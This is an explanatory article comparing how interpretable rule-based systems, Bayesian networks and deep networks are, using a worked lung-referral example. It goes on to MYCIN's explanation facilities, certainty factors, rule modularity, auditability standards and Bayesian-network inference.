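# How interpretable are rule-based systems, Bayesian networks and deep networks? Readable rules, causal questions and audits

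## What are the three kinds of system, and what is being compared?

In artificial intelligence (AI), interpretability is the extent to which a person can find out how a system gets from its input to its answer. This depends largely on how engineers built the system, and most comparisons include three designs: rule-based systems, Bayesian networks and deep networks.

A rule-based system reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules. Experts write the rules by hand, or an algorithm learns them from data. These systems include rule lists, where the program tries the rules in order until one applies; decision sets, where the order makes no difference; and decision trees, where each answer determines the next question.

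A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

A deep network is a neural network with many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes on a number, its activation, to units in later layers. Training sets the weights. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are deep networks.

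The usual view is that rule-based systems are the easiest to interpret, followed by Bayesian networks and then deep networks. Building all three for the same small decision makes this ranking easier to understand.

### The referral example

Suppose a clinic decides whether to refer a patient to a lung specialist from three findings: whether the X-ray is positive, whether the patient smokes, and whether the patient is short of breath. As a rule, the whole policy fits on one line:

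> Refer if the X-ray is positive AND (the patient smokes OR is short of breath).

A nurse using the decision tree answers at most three questions. She looks at the X-ray first and stops if it is negative. If it is positive, she asks whether the patient smokes, and she asks about breathing only if the patient is a non-smoker.

For the Bayesian version, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) gives the tables of a well-known toy network about lung cancer. Of its five variables, pollution and smoking are the parents of cancer, and cancer is the parent of the X-ray result and shortness of breath. In the tables, 30% of people smoke and 10% live with high pollution. In high pollution, the probability of cancer is 5% for smokers and 2% for non-smokers. In low pollution, it is 3% for smokers and 0.1% for non-smokers. The X-ray is positive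 for 90% of people with cancer and 20% of people without it. Shortness of breath affects 65% of people with cancer and 30% of people without it.

The graph determines how these numbers combine. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(pollution, smoker, cancer, X-ray, breath) = P(pollution) × P(smoker) × P(cancer | pollution, smoker) × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(breath | cancer)

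Ten numbers therefore describe all 32 combinations of values, where a table without the graph would need 31.

Suppose a smoker has a positive X-ray and is short of breath, but nobody has recorded their exposure to pollution. Averaging over pollution gives a starting probability of cancer of 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.032. The probability that a smoker has cancer and both signs is 0.032 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.0187, and the probability that a smoker has both signs without cancer is 0.968 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0581. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives this patient a 24.4% probability of cancer. The same arithmetic for the other seven kinds of patient fills in the table, and the last column shows the decisions of a clinic that refers patients whenever the probability exceeds 2%.

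| X-ray | Smoker | Short of breath | Probability of cancer | 2 × X-ray + smoker + breath | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | yes | yes | 24.4% | 4 | yes |
| positive | yes | no | 6.9% | 3 | yes |
| positive | no | yes | 2.8% | 3 | yes |
| negative | yes | yes | 0.9% | 2 | no |
| positive | no | no | 0.65% | 2 | no |
| negative | yes | no | 0.2% | 1 | no |
| negative | no | yes | 0.08% | 1 | no |
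| negative | no | no | 0.02% | 0 | no |

These are exactly the decisions the rule makes. Any cut-off between 0.9% and 2.7%, not just 2%, gives the same result.

The fifth column is for the neural version, a single threshold unit. It counts each finding as 1 for yes and 0 for no, doubles the X-ray, adds the other two, and recommends referral if the total is at least 3. The decisions are again the same. Other weights also reproduce the last column, such as 5 for the X-ray and 2 for each of the others, with a threshold of 6.

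So all three versions compute the same function by different steps. The rule checks conditions, the Bayesian network multiplies and divides probabilities, and the unit adds weights. The unit's total doesn't determine the probability of cancer, since one patient with a total of 3 has a 6.9% chance and another has a 2.8% chance.

The network also gives a doctor information that the other two versions can't. If she learns that the breathless non-smoker with the positive X-ray lives in low pollution, the network's probability falls from 2.8% to about 1%, which is below the cut-off for referral. With high pollution it rises to about 17%. The rule and the unit don't include pollution as an input. The network also gives a probability when a finding is missing. If the doctor knows only that a patient smokes, the probability is 3.2%, which is already above the cut-off, so the network and the rule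 agree only when all three findings are known. The same tables give a 22% chance that this smoker's X-ray will be positive, which neither the rule nor the unit can calculate.

The threshold unit is a poor stand-in for a real deep network. It has three weights, which a person chose and can check in her head, and its inputs have names. A deep network for the same clinic would more likely take the pixels of the X-ray image as input, and would have to compute "positive" across many unlabelled units. A reader cannot count on labelling those units one at a time afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Like a deep network, though, the threshold unit computes a weighted sum, and its weights come with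 no stated reason, so a reader has to work out that "2, 1, 1, threshold 3" means the same as the rule.

### Kinds of explanation

A behavioural explanation describes which inputs lead to which outputs, without reference to the system's inner workings. Barez and colleagues describe it as the study of input–output pairs from a finite set of tests, with the model treated as a black box. In the referral example, such an explanation can be complete because there are only eight possible inputs, but a tester who tries all eight still cannot tell which of the three versions she is testing. This limitation matters more in larger systems, where two models can agree on every test even though one relies on features that hold up elsewhere and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test data.

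A mechanistic explanation describes the inner parts and steps by which a system turns an input into an output. For the rule, these are given by its text; for the Bayesian network, by its graph, tables and arithmetic; and for the unit, by its weights and threshold. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the grounds for a diagnosis, and "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanations aimed at scientists. A full list of weights might satisfy a researcher with the right tools but be useless to the patient.

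Studying a system's behaviour can help explain its mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that success at a task does not show how a model carries it out, but they call a sharp split between behaviour and mechanism misleading at best. Researchers usually learn what an inner part does by changing it and watching the output. Well-chosen behavioural tests, on edge cases and breakdowns, can also narrow down the possible mechanisms. In the referral example, for instance, a tester can leave the X-ray blank, which is an input outside the original eight. The Bayesian network then gives a probability and the rule does not, so she can tell the two apart without inspecting how either works.

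A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. The statement can concern the system's output or the world, and people easily slide from one to the other. Consider a smoker with a positive X-ray and no shortness of breath, whom all three versions refer. Change "smoker" to "no", leave the X-ray alone, and all three withdraw the referral. That is a fact about the system's output. Whether this patient would have had a positive X-ray if he had never smoked is a question about the world, and there the X-ray cannot simply stay put, because smoking can cause the cancer that shows up on it. (Sufficient and contrastive reasons, which are sets of inputs that guarantee an output or whose change can alter it, concern only the system.)

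Much of the practical work on explanation deals only with the system itself. de Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that many methods search directly among input values for a change that flips the prediction, without an explicit causal model. These methods do not specify how changing one input would affect the others.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a loan example to quantify the difference. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5, so the lender declines. The formula alone implies that another 0.5 of income would be enough, but that falls short for anyone who spends part of the increase. If people spend a share α of any extra income, the applicant needs an extra 0.5 / (1 − α), which is 1 unit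 if α is one half. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income is enough.

Answering the question about the world requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved factors. Even with such a model, "what would have happened" and "what will happen if I act now" can have different answers. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is probably much the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed.

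### The criteria

Rule transparency means that a person can follow the steps from a system's inputs to its conclusion, and it is what people most often have in mind when they call a system interpretable. The literature commonly divides it into three levels. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A model is decomposable if a person can make sense of its parts separately, such as each input and each weight. The third level, algorithmic transparency, is the least settled. The same paper defines it as the mathematical process from input to output being open to scrutiny. On a literal reading, a deep network with published weights would satisfy that definition. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) faults neural networks at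 this level because their training only approximates a solution.

Simulatability depends on size as much as on design. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a neural network with a single unit as simulatable, but not a rule-based system with too many rules. All three referral versions are simulatable, though the Bayesian one requires working on paper. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* describes calling trees transparent and deep learning opaque as a convention, based partly on the fact that hardly anyone now uses a one-unit network.

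The causal queries criterion compares what the systems can work out about actions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value. In the toy network, observing a negative X-ray lowers a smoker's probability of cancer from 3.2% to about 0.4%. If a clerk types "negative" into the file by mistake, that is an intervention on the result, and the smoker's probability of cancer stays at 3.2%. The referral rule and the threshold unit cannot express this difference. The Bayesian network can, but only if its arrows stand for causes. Babakov and colleagues note that when an algorithm has learned the graph from data, the arrows often indicate only statistical dependence between variables.

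Auditability is the criterion most easily confused with the others. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed in advance, whether or not the system itself is transparent or explainable. The paper uses "transparency" to mean that information about a system is available, and "explainability" to mean making its processes understandable to people. Both help an auditor, but auditability also requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

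Official guidance also emphasises records. Under *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agencies must make decisions traceable and open to inspection across a system's whole life. The suggested logs include who modified the system, on what authority and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own, and sets out the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, during the run and afterwards. By these standards, a clinic using the one-line referral rule could still fail an audit if it changed the rule twice last year and kept no record of which version applied to which patients.

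### The received ranking

People tend to quote a passage from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter that circulated earlier as a draft, for the received view. In it, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when the bank receives applications from ten people whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

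Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to understand why or even how it discriminates. One based on decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor areas. The ten applications establish that the bank discriminates, which is a fact about behaviour, and the system's design matters for finding the mechanism behind it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also list transparency and auditability as separate requirements, alongside others such as predictability and resistance to manipulation.

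That passage groups trees and Bayesian networks together. The ranking of rules above Bayesian networks comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The post summarizes one common view, that "logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical methods", though people use statistical methods more. Muehlhauser did not claim a consensus. He also quoted the mortgage passage, and the two comparisons together rank rules as the most transparent, followed by Bayesian networks and then neural networks. He added in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

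The argument for caring about the order is that testing has limits. The referral example has eight possible inputs, but a system with 60 yes-or-no findings would have more than a billion billion. Someone who can inspect a system can also check it in other ways, up to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A commenter on the forum copy of the post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, gave the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method. A tester who runs it on 1,000 large random lists will find it fast, but an attacker who has looked inside can construct the rare list that makes it very slow. Proofs also have limits, mainly that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use, a point Muehlhauser quoted from the computer scientist John Fox.

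The US defence research agency DARPA made a related chart for its explainable-AI programme, plotting prediction accuracy against explainability for methods including neural nets, Bayesian belief nets and decision trees. DARPA labelled explainability "notional" on the chart, so the positions are judgements rather than measurements. That is weak support for an order that people repeat so often, and Muehlhauser left three questions about it open.

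The comparison may depend on scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which would be more transparent with 100,000 of each. MIRI's post suggests that the network might then have the advantage, since a user can at least ask it how probable X is. A forum reader objected that this assumes the network has a node that corresponds exactly to X and that the user knows which node it is. Another replied that a user can also ask many questions that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. Both points seem right, but they apply to different networks. The toy cancer network has a node for everything a doctor would ask about, while a large network learned from data may lack nodes for some of what its users want to know.

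Muehlhauser also doubted whether the categories correspond to transparency at all, because an engineer can in principle write a probabilistic model of the world either as logic or as a Bayesian network. The referral example illustrates his doubt on a small scale, since a patient reader can follow the same policy in all three designs. Whether the ranking holds for systems of realistic size is still disputed.

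His remaining question was how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from its interface. A good interface might make an obscure system much easier to follow, and a bad one can hide what a simple system is doing. A footnote cites Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship Vincennes shot down partly because one of the ship's displays was unclear.

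## Can a reader follow a rule-based system's reasoning?

Anyone can follow the referral rule because it fits on one line. Larger rule-based systems have hundreds or thousands of rules, and one rule's conclusion is often a condition of another, so a reader has to follow a chain of rules. The best-known attempt to show users that chain is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help physicians diagnose bacterial infections and choose antibiotics.

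### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give Rule 009 of MYCIN as an example. In simpler words, it is:

> If the organism is Gram-negative AND round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

"Gram-negative" is the result of a staining test, and *Neisseria* is a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

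The rule engine is the part of the program that determines which rules to apply and when. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and applies any rule whose conditions they satisfy. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* illustrates with two rules, "if B, then C" and "if A, then B". To establish whether C is true, the engine searches for a rule that concludes C and finds one that requires B. It then searches for a rule that concludes B, finds one that requires A, and asks the user whether A is true.

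MYCIN's goal was often to identify an organism. It took the rules that could establish the organism's identity and checked their conditions one by one. If a condition depended on a fact MYCIN had not yet established, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. If no rule could establish the fact, MYCIN prompted the physician for it.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY instead of answering. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established about the organism, that it was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displayed Rule 037, under which there is strong evidence (0.8) that such an organism, if caught outside hospital, belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,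 a family that includes *E. coli*. When the physician typed WHY again, the program gave the next step in its reasoning, which was to use the category in Rule 003 to identify the organism.

HOW worked in the opposite direction. When the physician asked how the program had established the point about oxygen, it cited Rule 027 and the certainty factors behind the conclusion. For the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

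The program could do this because it kept a record of the consultation, called a history tree. Each entry contained a goal, the rules the engine had tried and whether each had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The record also included rules that had failed, so a physician could ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus and find out what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

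This replay is a mechanistic explanation, and it is faithful because it shows the rules the engine actually ran. However, the explanation routines did not examine the engine's own code. Programmers had built their understanding of the engine into those routines, so a later change to the engine could have made the explanations wrong. At first, the replay also could not explain how the system selected drugs, because that step was written as ordinary program code rather than rules.

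### The reasons behind the rules

A reader can still be puzzled by a system's reasoning when the system replays it faithfully. William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and soon wrote an essay about why one short rule, against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, was so hard to understand. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

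The reasoning missing from MYCIN's rules became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children. Physicians avoid the drug because it builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN's rule contained only the child's age and the advice. A physician who knows the reason can also tell when to break the rule, such as when an infection threatens the child's life and is therefore a greater danger than discoloured teeth.

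MYCIN's WHY command could not explain why a rule was true. The program treated every WHY as a request for the rule that needed the information it was asking for, and for the goal of that rule.

The order of conditions also carried information that nobody had written down. Rule 535 concerns meningitis in alcoholics, and its conditions are, in order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
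3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of conditions joined by AND determines what a backward-chaining program investigates first, although it makes no logical difference. Checking age before alcoholism keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. The conditions about meningitis and bacteria recur in about 40 similar rules, and they make the program settle the general diagnosis before it considers particular bacteria. This is a sensible strategy, but the rules don't state it, so the replay shows the order of the questions without the reason for it.

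MYCIN asked some of its questions in an arbitrary order. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A physician reading the trace could not tell whether that order was deliberate.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's own review, makes the related criticism that MYCIN used the same if-then form for definitions, causes, rules of thumb and chance correlations. A rule based on the definition of *E. coli* as a Gram-negative rod would look much like one based on a run of left-handed patients at a single hospital.

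One argument for leaving out the reasons behind rules is that MYCIN performed well without them. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians often couldn't, or took a long time to give a tentative answer. An explanation also has to stop somewhere, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. But the reasons matter more for judging or changing a rule than for applying it. When Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy stated separately, they needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what the rules were for.

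William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, was an attempt to preserve the reasons behind a program's advice. The developer supplied a model of causes in the medical domain and general principles for treatment, and an automatic programmer derived the advice program from them and recorded each step. Swartout used it for a program that sets doses of digitalis, a heart drug. If a physician asked why the program asked for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose when calcium is high. Someone has to write the causal model first, and the explanations can be no better than that model.

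Clancey later doubted that more documentation would be enough. In his 1993 notes he argued that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it. A paediatrician who has seen stained teeth can follow the tetracycline rule without help, but a first-year student can't.

### Certainty factors

The experts behind MYCIN rarely offered rules that always hold, so most rules had a certainty factor between −1 and 1. The factor measures how much a rule's conditions increase belief in its conclusion, or decrease it if the factor is negative. A factor of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% probability.

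*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s that went online in 2016, gives the formulas for combining certainty factors. If two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, their combined factor is a + b − ab, so factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95. The engine multiplies the factors along a chain of rules. It takes the smallest factor for conditions joined by AND and the largest for conditions joined by OR.

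Each formula is simple, but their combined effect is hard to foresee. Suppose the referral rule has a certainty factor of 0.6, and a patient has a positive X-ray, smokes and is short of breath. Written as a single rule containing an OR, it supports referral with a factor of 0.6. MYCIN's developers encouraged experts to split such rules, which here gives one rule for smokers and another for breathless patients. This patient satisfies both, so the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. The two versions look equivalent to a reader, and without certainty factors they would be. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's developers acknowledge the discrepancy but doubt that it mattered much in practice.

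The chapter describes a more serious case. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2 when it checked the conditions of later rules, so one opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones.

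The developers changed the formula in about 1977. The new version divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99. The same rules and patient data then gave near-certainty instead of a result the program ignored. Someone who had read every rule but not the formula could not have predicted either outcome.

### Why adding a rule can change other conclusions

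Developers liked rules partly because they seemed modular. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes MYCIN's rules as chunks of knowledge that people were meant to be able to understand or modify independently. Whether they can depends on how the engine combines them. Here is the referral policy as a rule list, where the program stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the X-ray is negative, do not refer.
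2. If the patient smokes, refer.
3. If the patient is short of breath, refer.

If no rule applies, the clinic does not refer. The list makes the same decisions as the one-line rule, but rule 2 is misleading on its own, since the clinic doesn't refer smokers with negative X-rays. Moving rule 1 to the end would make the clinic refer six of the eight kinds of patient instead of three. Adding "if the patient had a clear scan last month, do not refer" at the top would mean some smokers are no longer referred, even though rule 2 hasn't changed. Without an order, rules 1 and 2 would conflict for a smoker with a negative X-ray, and the engine would need another way to choose between them.

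A deeper problem with uncertain rules is that adding or deleting one can make others incorrect. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) distinguish two kinds of modularity in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 paper that went online in 2013. Rules have syntactic modularity if a developer can add or delete one without having to edit the rest. They have semantic modularity if the rest also remain correct after the change. Rules that hold without exception have both kinds unless they contradict each other, but uncertain rules usually have only syntactic modularity.

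Their example uses two urns. The first contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws two balls without putting any back. The second ball is black. If the first ball was also black, this must be the first urn, because the second has only one black ball. If the first ball was white, seeing the second raises the chance that this is the first urn only from one third to one half. By the formula in the paper, the rule "if the second ball is black, this is the first urn" should have a certainty factor of 1 if the first ball was black and 0.5 if it was white, so no single number is right for both cases.

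Heckerman shows how sensible rules can combine to produce an error. A homeowner's system has the rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary", with a factor of 0.99. The alarm is also sensitive to earthquakes, so the developer adds two rules: "if the radio reports an earthquake, there was an earthquake" (0.9998) and "if there was an earthquake, the alarm sounds" (0.95). The engine multiplies the three factors and treats a radio report of an earthquake as evidence for a burglary, with a factor of 0.94. When the alarm is ringing, the report should make a burglary less likely, because an earthquake would explain the alarm.

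A developer might try to fix this by adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary. But that rule would also apply when nobody has heard an alarm, and in that case news of an earthquake should make no difference. Heckerman concludes that a correct version would need a separate rule for every combination of observations, which is inefficient and hard to modify. The added rules are reasonable when read alone, so a reader who checks rules one at a time will miss the error.

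### What happens as rule bases grow

MYCIN had about 500 rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used a much larger system, XCON, to work out the components and layout of its customers' computers. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a more structured rule language called RIME.

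At that rate, about 60 rules changed each week. A maintainer checking for interference between rules would have had 19 million pairs to consider. Not all of this counts against rules as a design, since Digital kept releasing new products and any configuration program would have needed frequent updates. But someone who had learned the whole rule base would have found half of it different a year later. An engineer could still trace a single XCON decision through the rules that produced it, but predicting the effect of an edit was much harder.

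Size is also a problem for rules learned from data. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) review 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from systems such as neural networks. They note that even decision trees, which people usually consider interpretable, become less so as the problem gets more complex.

### Rules learned by neural networks

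Researchers who learn rules from data often judge readability by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. These counts are easy to compute, but they are proxies for how well people can read the rules, and measuring that takes experiments.

Some recent systems train a neural network whose units stand for AND and OR, then convert it into rules. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained one on finished games of tic-tac-toe to predict whether × had won, and it recovered the winning conditions exactly. An earlier system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, adds up weighted rules in its final layer, and on the same task it spread the winning conditions across many units. Perreault and colleagues also report that their network learns fewer and simpler rules than the earlier system on ordinary tables of data.

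Converting a network into rules can reduce its accuracy. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, trained similar networks on ten datasets. Before conversion, the networks had the best F1 score on seven of the datasets (F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases). The usual conversion discards small weights and sets the rest to the same size, and the resulting rules perform worse than the network.

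They trace part of the loss to units such as one with five yes-or-no inputs and weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Its threshold is set so that it switches on only when inputs 1 and 5 are false and at least two of these three conditions hold: input 2 is false, input 3 is false, input 4 is true. That happens for 4 of the 32 possible input combinations. The best single rule from the usual conversion requires all five conditions, so it covers only one of the four. An exact translation takes three rules with four conditions each. Baugh and colleagues developed a method that finds such exact translations, and its rules come much closer to the original network's performance.

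The inaccurate translation looks better by the usual counts, though, because it has one rule and five conditions, while the other has three rules and twelve conditions. The counts also depend on the rule language. If it includes "at least two of", a single rule describes the unit exactly.

The counts also don't show whether a rule makes sense to its reader. MYCIN's tetracycline rule has only one condition, and it still puzzled Clancey. In learned rules, the conditions can be obscure too. For numerical data, Baugh and colleagues mostly use conditions of the form "this measurement is above that value", which a reader can check. For one dataset, they use a conventional neural network to generate the conditions, which they acknowledge are not inherently interpretable. A rule that combines two such conditions counts as short even if nobody can tell what either one means.

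## Can a reader follow a Bayesian network's reasoning?

A reader may want to follow a Bayesian network's model, which is the graph and its tables, or its inference, which is the calculation that updates the probabilities when someone enters a finding. The referral network's model has five named variables and ten numbers, and a doctor can check each of them. The inference is harder to follow. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* that people have trouble understanding these networks despite their reputation for transparency.

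Lacave and Díez write in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002) that Bayesian networks follow the laws of probability instead of imitating human reasoning. This gives them a firmer basis than MYCIN's certainty factors but makes their conclusions harder to explain. At the time of the review, most expert systems gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

### How a finding changes the probabilities

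The referral network's product of table entries has the same form in any network, with variables X₁ to Xₙ:

> P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The formula assumes that once a doctor knows the values of a variable's parents, she can learn more about it only from variables further down the arrows. For example, if she knows whether a patient has cancer, learning whether he smokes doesn't change the probability that his X-ray will be positive. The network therefore has no arrow from smoking to the X-ray, and a radiologist who disagrees can point out that one is missing.

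Inference starts from the tables. The probability of cancer before any tests is a sum over the four combinations of smoking and pollution:

> 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.01163

Before the X-ray, the probability of cancer is about 1.2%. Suppose the X-ray is positive. The probability of having cancer and a positive X-ray is 0.01163 × 0.90 = 0.01047, and the probability of having no cancer and a positive X-ray is 0.98837 × 0.20 = 0.19767. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives a 5.0% probability of cancer after the positive X-ray. A positive X-ray is 4.5 times as likely with cancer as without it, but so few people have cancer that 95% of positive results are false alarms.

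The X-ray also raises the probability that the patient smokes from 30% to 32%, and the probability of shortness of breath from 30.4% to 31.8%. Researchers call this process evidence propagation, and it works both along the arrows and against them.

### d-separation and explaining away

A rule called d-separation lets a reader work out from the graph alone whether one variable can provide information about another, given what she already knows. The answer depends on how the arrows meet, as three paths through the referral network show:

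| Path | Probability compared | Cancer status unknown | Patient has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking → cancer → X-ray | positive X-ray, for non-smokers / smokers | 20.2% / 22.2% | 90% / 90% |
| X-ray ← cancer → breath | shortness of breath, after a negative / positive X-ray | 30.1% / 31.8% | 65% / 65% |
| pollution → cancer ← smoking | patient smokes, in low / high pollution | 30% / 30% | 92.8% / 51.7% |

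Knowing that the patient has cancer makes smoking irrelevant to the X-ray, and the X-ray irrelevant to breathing. But it makes pollution and smoking, which were unrelated, relevant to each other. Among patients with cancer, 82.5% smoke. If a doctor learns that one of them lives in high pollution, the probability that he smokes falls to 51.7%.

This pattern is called explaining away. In low pollution, only 0.1% of non-smokers have cancer, so a patient with cancer is very probably a smoker. In high pollution, 2% of non-smokers have it, so smoking is less needed to explain the disease. The certainty-factor rules for the burglar alarm got this pattern wrong. In a Bayesian network, the pattern follows from the probability tables, so no extra rule is needed.

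The path between pollution and smoking also opens if the doctor has seen only an effect of cancer, such as a positive X-ray. But learning that pollution is high then lowers the probability of smoking only from 32.06% to 32.00%. A reader can use d-separation to check whether an influence is possible, but needs the probabilities to see how large it is.

Explaining away surprises people partly because the graph has no arrow between the two causes. Learning that a patient breathes dirty air changes how likely the doctor should think it is that the patient smokes, even though dirty air doesn't affect whether the patient smokes. When Babakov and colleagues introduced members of the public to Bayesian networks, they left explaining away out of the lesson because they thought it might be too difficult.

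Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, considers two shortcuts that could mislead people. One is to divide the probability between the possible causes, so that two equally common causes get one half each. This is nearly right for rare causes. But if each cause is present half the time and either one always produces the effect, the correct probability for each is two thirds, since both may be present. The other shortcut is to leave a cause's probability unchanged after its effect has occurred.

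A result can also surprise a user for simpler reasons. Suermondt and Cooper list several in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s. There may be too many findings to weigh up, the findings may conflict, or the user may not know how a finding is connected to the conclusion. She may also disagree with the people who built the network, in which case the inference may be sound and her disagreement is with the model.

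### Why large networks are hard to work through

Suermondt and Cooper used ALARM, a network of 37 variables for interpreting monitor readings during surgery. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be 137 billion combinations. Inference programs avoid listing them by passing messages, in which each part of the network sends its neighbours a summary of what its findings imply. The X-ray calculation did this on a small scale when it reduced four combinations of smoking and pollution to one number, 0.01163, and then used no other information about either variable.

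Sevilla (2021) explains in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* that message passing is exact if the graph has no loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Loops are common in realistic networks. For instance, smoking can cause both bronchitis and lung cancer, and either can make a patient breathless. The same evidence can then reach a variable by two routes, and simple message passing may count it twice.

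Exact methods deal with loops by handling groups of variables together. A graph's treewidth measures how large these groups must be. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) notes that the running time of every known exact algorithm grows exponentially with treewidth.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a large class of difficult search problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each yes-or-no unknown becomes a variable, further variables check the puzzle's conditions, and a final variable is true only if all the conditions hold. The final variable has a probability above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always calculated that probability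 quickly would also solve the puzzles quickly.

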